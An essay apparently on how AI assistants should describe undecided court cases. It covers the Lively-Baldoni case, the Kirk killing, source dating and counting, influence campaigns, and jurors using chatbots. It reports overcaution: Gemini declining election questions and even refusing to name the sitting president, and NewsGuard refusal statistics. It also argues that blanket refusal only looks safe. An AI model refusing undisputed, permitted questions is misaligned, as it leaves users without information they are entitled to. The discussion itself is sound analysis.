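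On 12 June Liman ruled on the one matter the settlement had left open. He awarded Lively legal fees under a California law that protects people who report sexual harassment from retaliatory defamation suits, but refused her request for triple and punitive damages because she had used the wrong procedure. Both sides again announced a win. The News International's *Justin Baldoni claims victory over Blake Lively in legal case* (2026) carries both statements, which are worth comparing with the ruling:

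- **Lively's lawyers** said there was "no evidence she acted with malice". Liman had written that there was none "on this record". Baldoni's side had the burden of proving malice and submitted only three witness extracts, mostly about where filming took place. Lively did not have to prove that her allegations were true.
- **Baldoni's lawyer, Bryan Freedman,** said that "there was no smear campaign". Liman had made no such finding, and in April he had been willing to let a jury decide the question. Freedman also described Lively's accusations as "a coordinated effort", so each side was now accusing the other of organising against it.

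The law firms' announcements were just as selective. Willkie (2026), which represented Lively, called the fee award "precedent-setting", and Meister Seelig & Schuster had called the April ruling "decisive". ABC News' *Judge grants Blake Lively $400,000 of $8M in legal fees she sought* (2026) reported that in August the court set the award at just over $400,000 of the $8 million she had sought. The employment lawyer Nisha Verma (2026) thought that both sides "have a right to claim victory", since each had won on significant issues. That seems a fair description of the legal results, but it leaves open whether there was a campaign.

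A related ruling could confuse an assistant further. *Justin Baldoni's Wayfarer Must Pay $170K in Damages* (Bryant, 2026) reports that in July a New York state court ordered Wayfarer to pay the New York Times $171,616.20 after its failed defamation suit over the newspaper's report on Lively's allegations. The order concerned the suit against the newspaper and is not a finding that Baldoni harassed anyone.

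If someone asks whether Baldoni ran a smear campaign against Lively, an assistant could answer:

> Lively alleged that Baldoni, his company and their publicists ran a campaign against her, and they denied it. In April 2026 a judge ruled that a jury could consider the claim, but the two sides settled before the trial. No court has decided whether there was a campaign. Lively later won some of her legal fees, but that ruling did not decide whether her allegations were true.

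When a court has to decide whether an influence campaign existed, an assistant may not state as fact that it did or didn't. If the case settles, the assistant still has to use the word "alleged", because no one will then make that finding.

This rule also affects how an assistant treats its search results. An assistant that discards every post critical of Lively as probably planted has tacitly accepted her side of the case, and one that treats all of those posts as spontaneous has accepted Baldoni's. The assistant can only judge each post by whether its content has independent support.

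Under this rule, people who really did run a covert campaign can deny it in court and benefit from years of cautious wording. An assistant can reduce this problem by describing the evidence, such as the text message, and saying who produced it. It can also break the phrase "smear campaign" into smaller questions about who contacted whom, what they said, whether it was true and who paid. Some of these may have undisputed answers. Brent Lehman, writing for the law firm Munck Wilson, notes that no one contested the authenticity of the messages behind the New York Times article, and that they tended to confirm discussions about strategic messaging against Lively. Confirming those discussions does not establish that they led to unlawful retaliation.

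### Motive in the Kirk case

An answer about motive can prejudge a case as easily as an answer about guilt. In autumn 2025 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, asked AI assistants to name a recent American assassination with a right-wing motive. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all named the killing of Charlie Kirk, according to the site's article *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’*.

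This contradicted the official account. Prosecutors cite text messages in which Robinson allegedly told his partner that he had "had enough" of Kirk's hatred, and Utah officials described him as left-leaning. Gemini's answer could not have been correct whatever the motive, because it listed the killing among incidents from the first half of 2025 and Kirk died in September.

ChatGPT listed the Kirk killing under right-wing assassinations, with the caveat that investigators had not confirmed a right-wing motive. On left-wing assassinations, it reported finding no clear recent cases and added that investigators had not confirmed a left-wing motive for the Kirk killing either. This difference in treatment, despite the same doubt about both motives, is the best evidence of bias in the analysis.

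The analysis is weak evidence of how often this happens. The Free Beacon doesn't report how many times it asked each question, and the wording encouraged the assistants to give an example even if no good one existed. Perplexity and Gemini gave different answers after the Free Beacon contacted the companies, and Google said its engineers could not reproduce Gemini's first answer.

The Washington Free Beacon's headline refers to "Charlie Kirk's Killer", and the line below names Robinson, who had not been tried. The site's newsletter, *AI Dubs Charlie Kirk's Killer 'Right-Wing'*, did the same. An assistant that retrieved either page to correct its answer about motive could make the more serious error of treating Robinson as guilty.

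The assistant would do better to reject the premise, because on the prosecution's account the killing doesn't belong on a list of right-wing assassinations. Anyone who lists it as a left-wing one should mark that as an unproven accusation. The assistant should also cite prosecutors as the source for the messages, since the defence may still dispute what the messages mean or whether the jury should see them.

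### Opinions on guilt and forecasts of the verdict

Users also ask assistants whether a defendant did it, or how likely a conviction is. These are different questions, because someone can believe a defendant is innocent and still expect the jury to convict.

There is a reasonable argument for answering when a user asks how a case will end. Lawyers and commentators make such predictions in public, so an assistant that refuses may only send the user to a less careful source. Some people have practical reasons to ask, such as an employee wondering whether their company will survive a fraud trial. Assistants also estimate the chances of many other events, and a forecast that gives its reasons may be more honest than a vague answer that hints at the same conclusion.

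An assistant that estimates the chance of a conviction hasn't heard the witnesses and doesn't know what evidence the judge will exclude. A campaign may also have shaped much of what it has read, and a figure like 80% hides all of these problems. General conviction rates don't help much, because they often include people who pleaded guilty and so reveal little about someone contesting the charge. A popular assistant might also give much the same figure to thousands of potential jurors. They might take it for a measurement, whereas they would probably recognise a columnist's prediction as one person's opinion.

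*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, a study from September 2026, gives some further reason for caution. In it, 20 language models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. On average, the most common decision in a case accounted for only 64.5% of decisions, and the simulated jurors were unanimous in just three cases. The researcher designed the cases to be controversial and varied the defendants as well as the jurors, so the 64.5% figure does not measure how often the models were wrong.

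In a study of simulated jurors, adding a courtroom statement by the defendant made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient by an average of 0.55 points on a 15-point severity scale, but made Qwen3 harsher by 0.59 points. These changes were small because most decisions stayed the same. Across the models, simulated conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones. An assistant's forecast of a verdict could therefore depend on which model the user chose and what kind of juror it simulated. The study can't show how accurate a forecast would be, because the simulated jurors never deliberated and there were no real verdicts to compare with their decisions.

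On balance, an assistant should not give an opinion on guilt or a probability of conviction while proceedings are active. It can explain what the prosecution has to prove, which points the sides dispute and what the court will decide next. Some users with good reasons for asking will get less than they wanted. Once the case is over, most of the objections to giving an opinion no longer apply, and an assistant can discuss whether a conviction looks unsafe as long as it states the conviction first.

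### What developers' own standards cover

The large AI developers publish rules for how their assistants should behave, and revise them often. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly, and avoid false balance on factual matters. It also told them not to reveal private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available online, but let them disclose more about public figures.

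Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and to offer balanced information where informed people disagree. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh privacy and the rule of law, among other values.

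Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without sharing their own. They also tell Gemini to avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but that list omits reputation. In 2025 xAI published instructions telling Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Looking for sources from all parties is good advice for a court case, but assuming media bias could lead Grok to discount a reporter who attended the hearing in favour of people who didn't. xAI's acceptable-use policy forbids users to violate other people's privacy, but it doesn't cover how Grok should describe a defendant.

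None of these documents appears to contain a specific rule for undecided court cases, and their general rules don't fully cover them. An instruction to speak plainly when the evidence is clear suits settled facts such as the shape of the Earth, but it could lead an assistant to declare a defendant guilty because the prosecution's evidence looked strong and nobody had yet answered it. Developers could fix this by adding a sentence that tells assistants to treat guilt and liability as open questions while a case is active, however strong the published evidence seems.

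### When the developer is a party

Sometimes the company that makes the assistant is a party to the case. In Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its non-profit mission. OpenAI denied this and countersued, accusing him of a campaign of harassment. A user who distrusted ChatGPT's account of the dispute and asked Musk's Grok instead would still be relying on a product made by one of the parties. Claude also has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic competes with both companies.

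Some published standards address this conflict of interest. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal in itself. Anthropic asks Claude to assess Anthropic as candidly as it would anyone else, but also to consider the legal and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company. These two instructions might conflict when Claude answers frankly about a lawsuit against Anthropic. In July 2025, after users noticed Grok searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, xAI told it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

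Suppose a state sues an assistant's developer because the company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers, and the state argues that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If the company has acknowledged the break-in, the assistant would be protecting its maker by calling it "alleged". The state's claim that the safeguards were inadequate is still only an allegation, and the assistant should neither accept nor dismiss it.

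An assistant whose developer is a party to the case should say so first. It should then use the same wording as for any other case and link to both sides' court filings. Declining to discuss the case would suit a company that wanted less attention, even if it looked modest. Outsiders can check for favouritism by asking the assistant the same questions about this case and a similar suit against a competitor, then comparing how often it writes "alleged", how early it mentions each company's denial and which facts it leaves out.

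## Checking dates and sources while a case is moving

A neutrally worded answer can still be wrong if it is out of date. For example, an assistant might write that prosecutors have charged a nurse with theft, "which she denies", a week after a jury acquitted her. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and trust a claim so new that nobody has had time to check it. Avoiding both mistakes is hard because the newest page is the most likely to give the case's current status, but also the most likely to contain an unchecked rumour.

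### Where errors of time come from

Searching the web doesn't always correct what a model learned in training, because the model may disregard what it finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen, et al., 2026) tested six chatbots on current news and attributed 8.2% of their errors to models overriding the pages they had retrieved with their own reasoning or earlier beliefs. A model trained on hundreds of articles about a man awaiting trial could likewise discount the one new article reporting that prosecutors have dropped the charges.

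A search tool may read a cached copy of a page instead of the live one and miss a correction the newspaper made an hour ago. Many outdated articles never get a correction, because they were right when they appeared.

Ranking newer pages higher gives unchecked claims an advantage. Search engines often rank pages higher if they look recently updated, and even fixing a typo can reset a page's date. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether language models have the same preference when they sort search results. Seven models ranked 100 passages for each query. The researchers then added invented publication dates at one-year intervals, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the passages again, all seven moved newer-looking ones towards the top, shifting the average date of the top ten forward by up to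 4.78 years.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were less affected, so current assistants may well be less affected too. Favouring new pages makes sense when someone asks what stage a trial has reached, but dates are easy to change. A site can put today's date on a year-old rumour about a defendant, and a model that favours new pages may rank it above the court report that disproved it.

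### What the news studies found

The best-known study of AI assistants and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

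The study calls outdated facts one of the most common issues, but its headline figures don't separate them from other accuracy problems. Outdated facts can therefore have seriously affected at most a fifth of the answers, and probably far fewer. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April 2025. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it gave the 2024 result a month after the 2025 vote. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the study, describes an answer that left Sweden out of NATO because it relied on a 2023 article, which it cited correctly.

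Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in a British prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened the investigation after he was exonerated, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had done so while the appeal was still under way. ChatGPT had put two real events in the wrong order, which the BBC's reviewer called "materially unfair" to the police.

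The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they compete with assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Their prompts also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini in particular to credit broadcasters it hadn't consulted. The assistants were also improving, and the share of BBC-reviewed answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

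The EBU doesn't appear to have published a follow-up to its October 2025 study in 2026. It was still drawing attention to the subject in July, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted the October 2025 figures. The closest counterpart is a study by Suzgun and colleagues. Over two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages. The six chatbots tested averaged 88.1% accuracy, and the best four scored above 90%. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 71%.

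These results look much better than the EBU's, partly because the models were newer and partly because the studies measured different things. An answer could get a fact right and still fail the EBU's test by citing a page that didn't support it.

Suzgun and colleagues classified only 27 of 1,497 errors as confusion about time. They think this is an undercount, because many of the answers that relied on the wrong source also confused dates. The study probably understated the problem further, because each question gave the current date and asked about a detail in that day's news. It therefore rarely tested whether a chatbot would notice that an older status had changed. Another 23 errors came from dropping a qualifier, such as "proposed" as opposed to "enacted". In court reporting, the same mistake would present a request to dismiss a case as a dismissal.

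More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing useful. Many of these involved very local details and people whom few outlets had covered, as most criminal trials do. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and the chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Someone asking in Hindi about a trial in Kanpur might therefore get an answer based on a short English summary that leaves out the latest hearing.

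### A procedure for dating an answer

An assistant can avoid many of these errors by working through four steps before it describes an active case:

1. Find the latest official record, such as a ruling or the court's list of filings, and take the case's procedural status from it. If no record is online, use the newest report by someone who attended the hearing.
2. Give a date for each fact that could change, using the date of the event and not the date of the page.
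3. Say which relevant claims nobody has confirmed.
4. State when the search took place and, if possible, when the next hearing is due.

The assistant should first look for whatever would make its answer wrong. A search for a defendant's name and "arrested" will mostly return articles about the arrest. Adding "acquitted", "dismissed", "settled" or "appeal" makes the assistant more likely to find later developments. It should also check any status assumed in the question, since "When will she be sentenced?" presupposes a conviction. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions but between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle false detail.

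If the assistant had dated each event, it would probably have caught the mistake about Sullivan, because it would have had to put the new investigation and the end of the appeal in order. A page's publication date doesn't reliably show when the events happened. An article published on Friday may describe a ruling from Tuesday, and a judge may announce a decision weeks before the written reasons appear.

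The third step needs careful wording, because finding no report of something is different from finding a denial. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. In a criminal case, an assistant should write "police have denied that there was a second suspect" only if police have said so. If it found no mention of a second suspect, it should write that instead.

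For Tyler Robinson's case, an answer that follows the procedure could read:

> As of 5 December 2026, Tyler Robinson is awaiting trial on charges including aggravated murder. He has pleaded not guilty. A judge sent the case to trial on 1 September. On 9 November, the judge scheduled jury selection for 21 June 2028. The next hearing is due on 14 January 2027. This summary draws on reports of events up to 19 November, so it may miss later filings.

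The assistant should also treat its information as possibly out of date once the next scheduled hearing has passed. If someone asks on 20 January and the assistant still finds nothing newer than November, it should say that a hearing was due on 14 January and that it couldn't find the result. Checking the hearing date won't reveal unscheduled events, such as a plea deal or the settlement that ended Lively's case two weeks before trial. People also return to old conversations, so the assistant should search again if a follow-up question comes a week later.

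Once a case has ended, an assistant should put the outcome at the start of its answer, much as the EU's top court required for some search results in *GC v. CNIL*. It can leave dates off facts that won't change, such as where the alleged offence took place, because dates can clutter a short answer.

### Ranking the sources

The table ranks sources by how well they establish what has happened in a case.

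| Source | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment or verdict | What the court decided | A higher court may overturn it, and a judgment may recount allegations that the judge only assumed to be true |
| Docket, the court's list of filings and orders | The current stage and the next hearing | Entries are terse, can appear late and may omit sealed documents |
| Charging document | The exact charges | It contains only the prosecution's account, and prosecutors can amend it |
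| Report by a journalist in court | What witnesses and lawyers said | The journalist has to select and shorten, and may attend only some of the hearings |
| Statement by a party or its lawyer | That side's position | The speaker wants to win |
| Anonymous post | A lead to check elsewhere | Nobody answers for it, and the writer may know nothing |

The ranking of sources depends on the question. A statement from the defence lawyer is a better source than the charging document for how a defendant responds to the charges. A good court reporter may be more useful than the docket for understanding a hearing, since a docket entry might read only "motion denied".

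Charging documents and civil complaints are easy to misuse because they look official, but they prove only that someone made an allegation. Almost anyone who can pay the fee can file a civil complaint containing an accusation, and laws protecting fair reports of court proceedings then make it safer for newspapers to repeat it. A campaign could sue just to get an accusation reported this way. "In a complaint filed on 3 March, X alleges that Y stole the money" is accurate, while "Court documents reveal that Y stole the money" presents the accusation as fact. Documents attached to a filing, such as emails or bank records, can be stronger evidence, but the party filing them chose which ones to include.

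In many places the best sources on the list are hard to reach. American federal courts charge for most of the documents in their online dockets, and access to state court files varies. English juries don't give reasons, so a criminal trial there often ends without a published judgment. German courts usually remove the parties' names from the judgments they publish, and many judgments never appear online. An assistant then has to depend on journalists, and sometimes it can't read their work either. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, three of the six chatbots cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of answers, probably in part because the BBC restricts automated access to its site. Those chatbots often reached the right answer through other outlets, but a date or the word "alleged" can be lost each time a story is retold.

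### Why counting sources misleads

People often feel surer of a claim when they see it in five places. Whether they should depends on how the reports came about, and a short calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose that, before reading anything, an assistant gives a rumour about a defendant odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of being true. (Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).) Suppose also that a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. Each such report then multiplies the odds by three, provided the reports are independent, meaning that once the truth of the rumour is fixed, the appearance of one report doesn't make another more or less likely.

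| What the assistant finds | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1/4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Five independent reports | 1/4 × 3⁵ | 243 to 4 | 98% |
| One report and four copies of it | 1/4 × 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Five reports that a campaign would publish either way | 1/4 × 1⁵ | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the last three rows of the table, the five pages may look much the same on screen, yet the rumour's truth ranges from almost certain to unlikely. Mixed cases fall in between. If two of the five reports are independent and three are copies, the odds that the rumour is true are 9 to 4, or about 69%.

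A campaign's reports should leave the claim's probability at 20%, neither raising nor lowering it, because the operators would have published them whether or not the claim was true. Campaigns sometimes promote true claims, so an assistant that discovers a campaign should ignore its reports and judge the claim on the other evidence.

The threefold figure is only an illustration, and real reports differ greatly in how much evidence they add. A newspaper that reprints a news agency's story adds almost none, while one that telephones the court and gets the same answer adds evidence of its own. Nobody can assign exact numbers to these reports during a search. An assistant should therefore focus on tracing where a claim came from, because finding more copies won't help. Chen and colleagues' experiments with planted pages suggest that models are poor at tracing claims when the copies are worded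 differently.

### Signs of a shared origin

A shared mistake is one of the better signs that reports come from the same source. Reporters working separately will often agree that a suspect is 34, but they are unlikely to misspell his street in the same way. Identical quotations, the same cropped photograph and links that all lead back to one post are also useful signs. If eight articles about an arrest contain only the same four facts, their writers have probably relied on one another or on the same statement.

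All of these signs have innocent explanations. Newspapers reprint agency reports word for word, and journalists who copy a police press release also copy its mistakes. Dozens of articles may appear within minutes of each other because a hearing has just ended. Sites can share a web host or an advertising account because they belong to the same local newspaper group. The signs are therefore much better evidence that reports share an origin than that somebody is hiding that origin.

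Researchers find it hard to measure how often such signs are wrong, because they need to know who produced the material and operators rarely tell them. The share of warnings that are false also depends on how common campaigns are. For example, a test might flag 90% of planted clusters of articles and wrongly flag 10% of ordinary ones. If one cluster in 20 is planted, then out of 1,000 clusters the test correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. If half of the clusters were planted, only a tenth of its warnings would be false. A test that works well on a set of known propaganda sites could therefore perform badly on ordinary crime news.

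Eight articles that rest on one press release count as one source, even if every editor acted in good faith. So for most answers, the assistant doesn't need to work out whether anyone is hiding a connection.

### Open search or a fixed list

Tracing sources takes time, and developers could avoid some of that work by limiting an assistant to sources they have already checked. ChatEurope, a European media project, runs a chatbot that uses only verified news articles. But such an assistant can't answer questions its sources don't cover.

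Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. Before a referendum on resuming Iceland's EU membership talks, they tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. A Google Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the open web. From early May to the start of July 2026, five students with knowledge of European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

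The reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the answers from the fixed collection. The figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag the collection's articles only as outdated. The web figure is still worrying, though most of the flags came from a single reviewer's judgement. Reviewers commonly objected that a page was partisan or an opinion piece, or that a primary source was available.

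The model answered the question 91.5% of the time with web search and 48.5% of the time with the collection. When it couldn't answer from the collection, it usually said that it didn't have enough material. Among answers that addressed the question, accuracy was similar, at 89% for the collection and 85% for the web, but reviewers rated more of the collection's answers as nearly ready to publish. Well-written web answers were no more likely than poorly written ones to have sound sources, so a reader can't judge the sources by the quality of the prose.

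The collection dated from 2011 to 2013, which makes it a poor model for court cases. An archive frozen on the day of an arrest would give the wrong status for the rest of the case. A fixed list of websites, such as the court's own site and a few outlets that send reporters to hearings, would stay current because those sites keep publishing, but it would miss trials that only a small local paper covers. Choosing the list is also an editorial decision, and most users will never see that a developer left out a defendant's local newspaper.

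Asking a model to prefer good sources doesn't achieve much. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted domains in the model's instructions, the share of citations to those domains rose from 12% to only 21%. Small technical changes had a surprisingly large effect. In the main test, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In a separate run a few days apart, the same model cited RÚV 50 times when it used a different citation format.

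For an active case, it seems best to search in two stages. The assistant's software, and not just its instructions, should make it search court records and established court reporting first and take the procedural status only from them. It can then search the open web for what those sources leave out, and tell the user which parts of the answer come from the open web. If the first search finds nothing about an alleged arrest, the assistant should say so before it mentions any web rumour. This would be slower than a single search, and it would still fail where courts publish little and reporters rarely attend.

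### When to mention a suspected campaign

An assistant can usually discount a campaign's pages without accusing anyone of running a campaign. It can say, "Five sites make this claim, but all of them cite the same anonymous post," which explains the problem with the evidence in a way the user can check. An assistant should normally use this kind of wording when the only evidence of coordination is that the pages are similar.

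An assistant is justified in mentioning suspected coordination when it bears on the claim the user asked about and someone has published evidence that goes beyond similarity between posts. A social media company that removes a network of accounts can often see login records and payments that outsiders can't. A researcher may have obtained a contract with a publicity firm or published a method that tests ordinary explanations such as activism. An assistant that has only read search results has none of this, so its own suspicion isn't enough. It should name whoever made the finding, give the date and explain what the finding leaves open. If a court is still deciding whether the campaign exists, the assistant has to keep calling it alleged.

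If a user asked whether online support for Rodrigo Duterte was genuine, Cyabra's finding that fake accounts had driven praise of him would meet this standard. The assistant should attribute the finding to Cyabra, give its date and add that it doesn't show who ran the accounts. If the user asked only what Duterte was accused of, the finding would be irrelevant and might suggest that he organised the accounts.

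A false accusation of coordination can help one side as much as a planted story can. Suppose residents of a town post that they saw police officers mistreat a suspect, and several use the same phrases because they belong to the same neighbourhood group. If an assistant describes the posts as a bot campaign, it discredits possible witnesses and helps the police. Potential jurors who believe the accusation may also hold it against the defendant, who may never have heard of the group. A party that expects criticism therefore has a reason to say its critics are fake. As with any other accusation, an assistant should check who made it, what evidence they gave, and whether the accused have replied.

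Saying nothing about an influence campaign can also leave users misinformed. If a platform has already removed a network that invented a confession, a user who asks about the confession needs to know that, because copies may stay online for years. The assistant should first say that it found no court record or reliable report of a confession, and then mention the network as a likely reason the story is so widespread.

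## When to answer, how much to say, and to whom

Even a correct, up-to-date answer can harm a trial if it tells a juror something the judge has excluded. An assistant can reduce that risk by saying less, but that leaves more rumours unanswered. How much it should say depends on the stage of the case, what the user wants to know and sometimes who the user is.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant can refuse to discuss an undecided case, point to official sources, summarise the public record, or answer in full, including the disputed evidence.

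| Policy | What the user learns | Risk to the trial | Harm to the people named | What a campaign gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Almost nothing | None from the answer, but the user may look elsewhere | No new accusation, but no correction of an old one | Its rumours go unanswered |
| Point to official sources | The charge and the dates, if the user can find and follow the documents | Low | Low, though a charging document gives only one side | Little, unless it has filed a lawsuit of its own |
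| Summarise the record | The stage, the charge, the response and what the sides dispute | Fairly low | Some, because the names spread further | Little, if the assistant traces each claim |
| Answer in full | The most | High before a jury trial | High if the evidence turns out to be wrong | A chance to have its claims repeated |

If an assistant refuses to discuss any subject that looks manipulated, an organised group can stop it from giving an accurate account just by posting a lot of rubbish about that subject. Refusing has this drawback even though it looks like the safest option for the company.

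Linking to official sources helps people who have time to read them and whose court publishes them for free. Some users will read only the charging document and get a more one-sided picture than a short summary would have given them. The policy fails badly where a government controls the courts and also runs the influence campaign, because the official record may then be part of the campaign.

Journalists and researchers usually want a full answer. But a full answer repeats evidence that the judge may exclude, and an assistant can't reliably tell a journalist from a potential juror.

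For most users, a summary of the record is the best default. If someone asks about a particular rumour, the assistant can also say whether the record supports it. It should refuse to name a protected complainant, and it can usually answer in full once the case has ended.

### What happened to the election restrictions

AI companies have already tried the two most cautious policies on elections. In early 2024, election officials and other experts convened by the AI Democracy Projects rated about half of the answers that five leading models gave to voters' questions as inaccurate. Google had already announced that its chatbot would decline many election questions, and during 2024 Gemini told users to try Google Search instead. OpenAI had ChatGPT send Americans who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. The company counted about a million such referrals in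 the month before the November election, though that figure doesn't show how many people followed them.

Perplexity, by contrast, opened an election page with data from the Associated Press and a voting charity. The Verge found that the page's summary of the candidates did not mention that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dropped out. An assistant would make the same kind of error by giving a defendant's outdated procedural status.

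Google kept its restrictions in place after the election. In March 2025, Kyle Wiggers reported for TechCrunch that Gemini still declined to name the sitting president and vice president, while rival chatbots answered political questions. A rule meant to prevent errors about voting was now blocking answers about undisputed facts. Elsewhere, refusals were becoming rare. The EBU and BBC study of mid-2025 recorded them for only about 0.5% of its questions, some of which were about elections.

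NewsGuard's audits give some idea of what replaced the refusals. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose by 17 percentage points and the share debunking one rose by 14. So the extra answers were split fairly evenly between helpful and harmful ones. Each audit used different false claims, and the chatbots had also gained web search, so these increases can't be attributed entirely to the end of refusals.

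It is harder for an AI assistant to redirect people to an official source about a court case than about an election. American voters can look up their polling place on one official site, but trials have no such site, and a newly arrested suspect may have no public court file. An assistant that refuses to discuss an election also does so for only a few months, while it would have to refuse to discuss Tyler Robinson's case until at least the second half of 2028.

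### Does refusal send people to worse sources?

People who oppose refusals often argue that a disappointed user will find the rumour somewhere else. Whether this makes refusal worse than answering depends on three quantities: the share of users whom the assistant's answer would mislead (*a*), the share who look elsewhere after a refusal (*s*), and the share of those who are misled there (*m*). Refusal misleads fewer people than answering only if *s* × *m* is less than *a*.

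If an assistant's answer would mislead 10% of users and other sources would mislead 25%, refusing misleads fewer people only when fewer than 40% of users keep looking after the refusal. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many users keep looking when the question is about a court case. The share is probably high for a famous trial, because people who have typed a question already want to know the answer. In NPR's comparison, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, which suggests that other sources are often more misleading than an assistant's answer.

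The argument is weaker in the first hours after an arrest, when the assistant may have found only planted pages. Its answer could then be as bad as anything else the user would find, and more persuasive. Even then, as in the Mallinson case, it can say which claims nobody has confirmed instead of repeating the rumour or refusing to answer. The calculation also leaves out people who already believe the rumour when they ask, whom the assistant can correct only by answering.

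### Jurors who consult an assistant

Public reports of jurors using AI assistants are still rare. One of the clearest comes from a murder trial in Georgia. During jury selection in June 2026, a court clerk told the judge that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that the judge held the person in contempt, released the entire group and rescheduled the trial for November. The defendant, who denies killing her husband and says he took his own life, had been waiting for trial since before the pandemic. Sharing any outside information was enough to spoil the panel, whether or not ChatGPT's answer was accurate.

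If a court learns of a juror's outside research only after the verdict, it may let the verdict stand. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Musselman* (2026) summarises a healthcare fraud case in which the defendant sought a new trial over evidence of such research. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2026. The summary doesn't mention AI, but a defendant may likewise have no remedy if a juror reads an AI assistant's answer about the case.

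Jurors may also ask about the law without asking about the case. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) gives the example of a juror who asks for the standard for negligence. The answer may sound authoritative and include citations, yet overlook which state's law applies or whether the case is civil or criminal. The article advises defence lawyers to ask potential jurors directly about their AI use and to request instructions that forbid generative AI by name. This suggests that such instructions aren't yet standard. Naming AI seems worthwhile, since a juror could sincerely think that a ban on "internet research" doesn't cover asking a chatbot to explain a word.

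When a user says they are on a jury, the assistant should stop discussing the case and decline to define legal terms from it. It should suggest sending a written question to the judge, who can give the definition that applies. The juror loses little this way, because the judge's answer is free and the lawyers can object if it is wrong. Critics could reasonably complain that the rule penalises honest users, since someone who hides their role gets an answer, but jurors who disclose their role are also the most likely to follow the advice.

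The assistant can still help a juror with parking, a letter to an employer or the strain of sitting through a distressing trial, as long as the conversation leaves out the evidence. After the trial, a former juror can read about it like anyone else. In England and Wales, though, it is generally a crime to disclose what jurors said in their deliberations, so an assistant shouldn't encourage a former juror to do so.

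During jury selection and the trial, an assistant should open its answer with one line telling anyone on the jury to put their questions to the judge. The line has to come before the facts, because a juror who sees it at the end has already read them. This is better than asking every user about their role in the case. If 3,000 people ask about a trial and two are jurors, the question interrupts the other 2,998 and achieves little, since the two jurors have already ignored the judge and may lie.

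### A judge's message to AI agents

A federal judge in Illinois has asked AI systems to give a similar warning to people in the courtroom. At a hearing on 12 November 2026 in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, an employment case, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed that the plaintiff's lawyer typed on his phone after each question and then read out the reply. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that her order of 30 November imposed no penalty and that the lawyer told Reuters he had used AI responsibly. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she also changed her court's guidelines to bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI in oral argument or at trial.

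The message to AI systems is in a footnote addressed to "any AI agent reading this order". Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) paraphrases it as saying that an agent that identifies a user seeking legal analysis during a hearing or trial should warn them that courts generally frown on this. The agent should also advise the user to check the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge's own requirements. On this account the footnote doesn't mention jurors, so it would be wrong to cite it as an order on how assistants should treat jurors.

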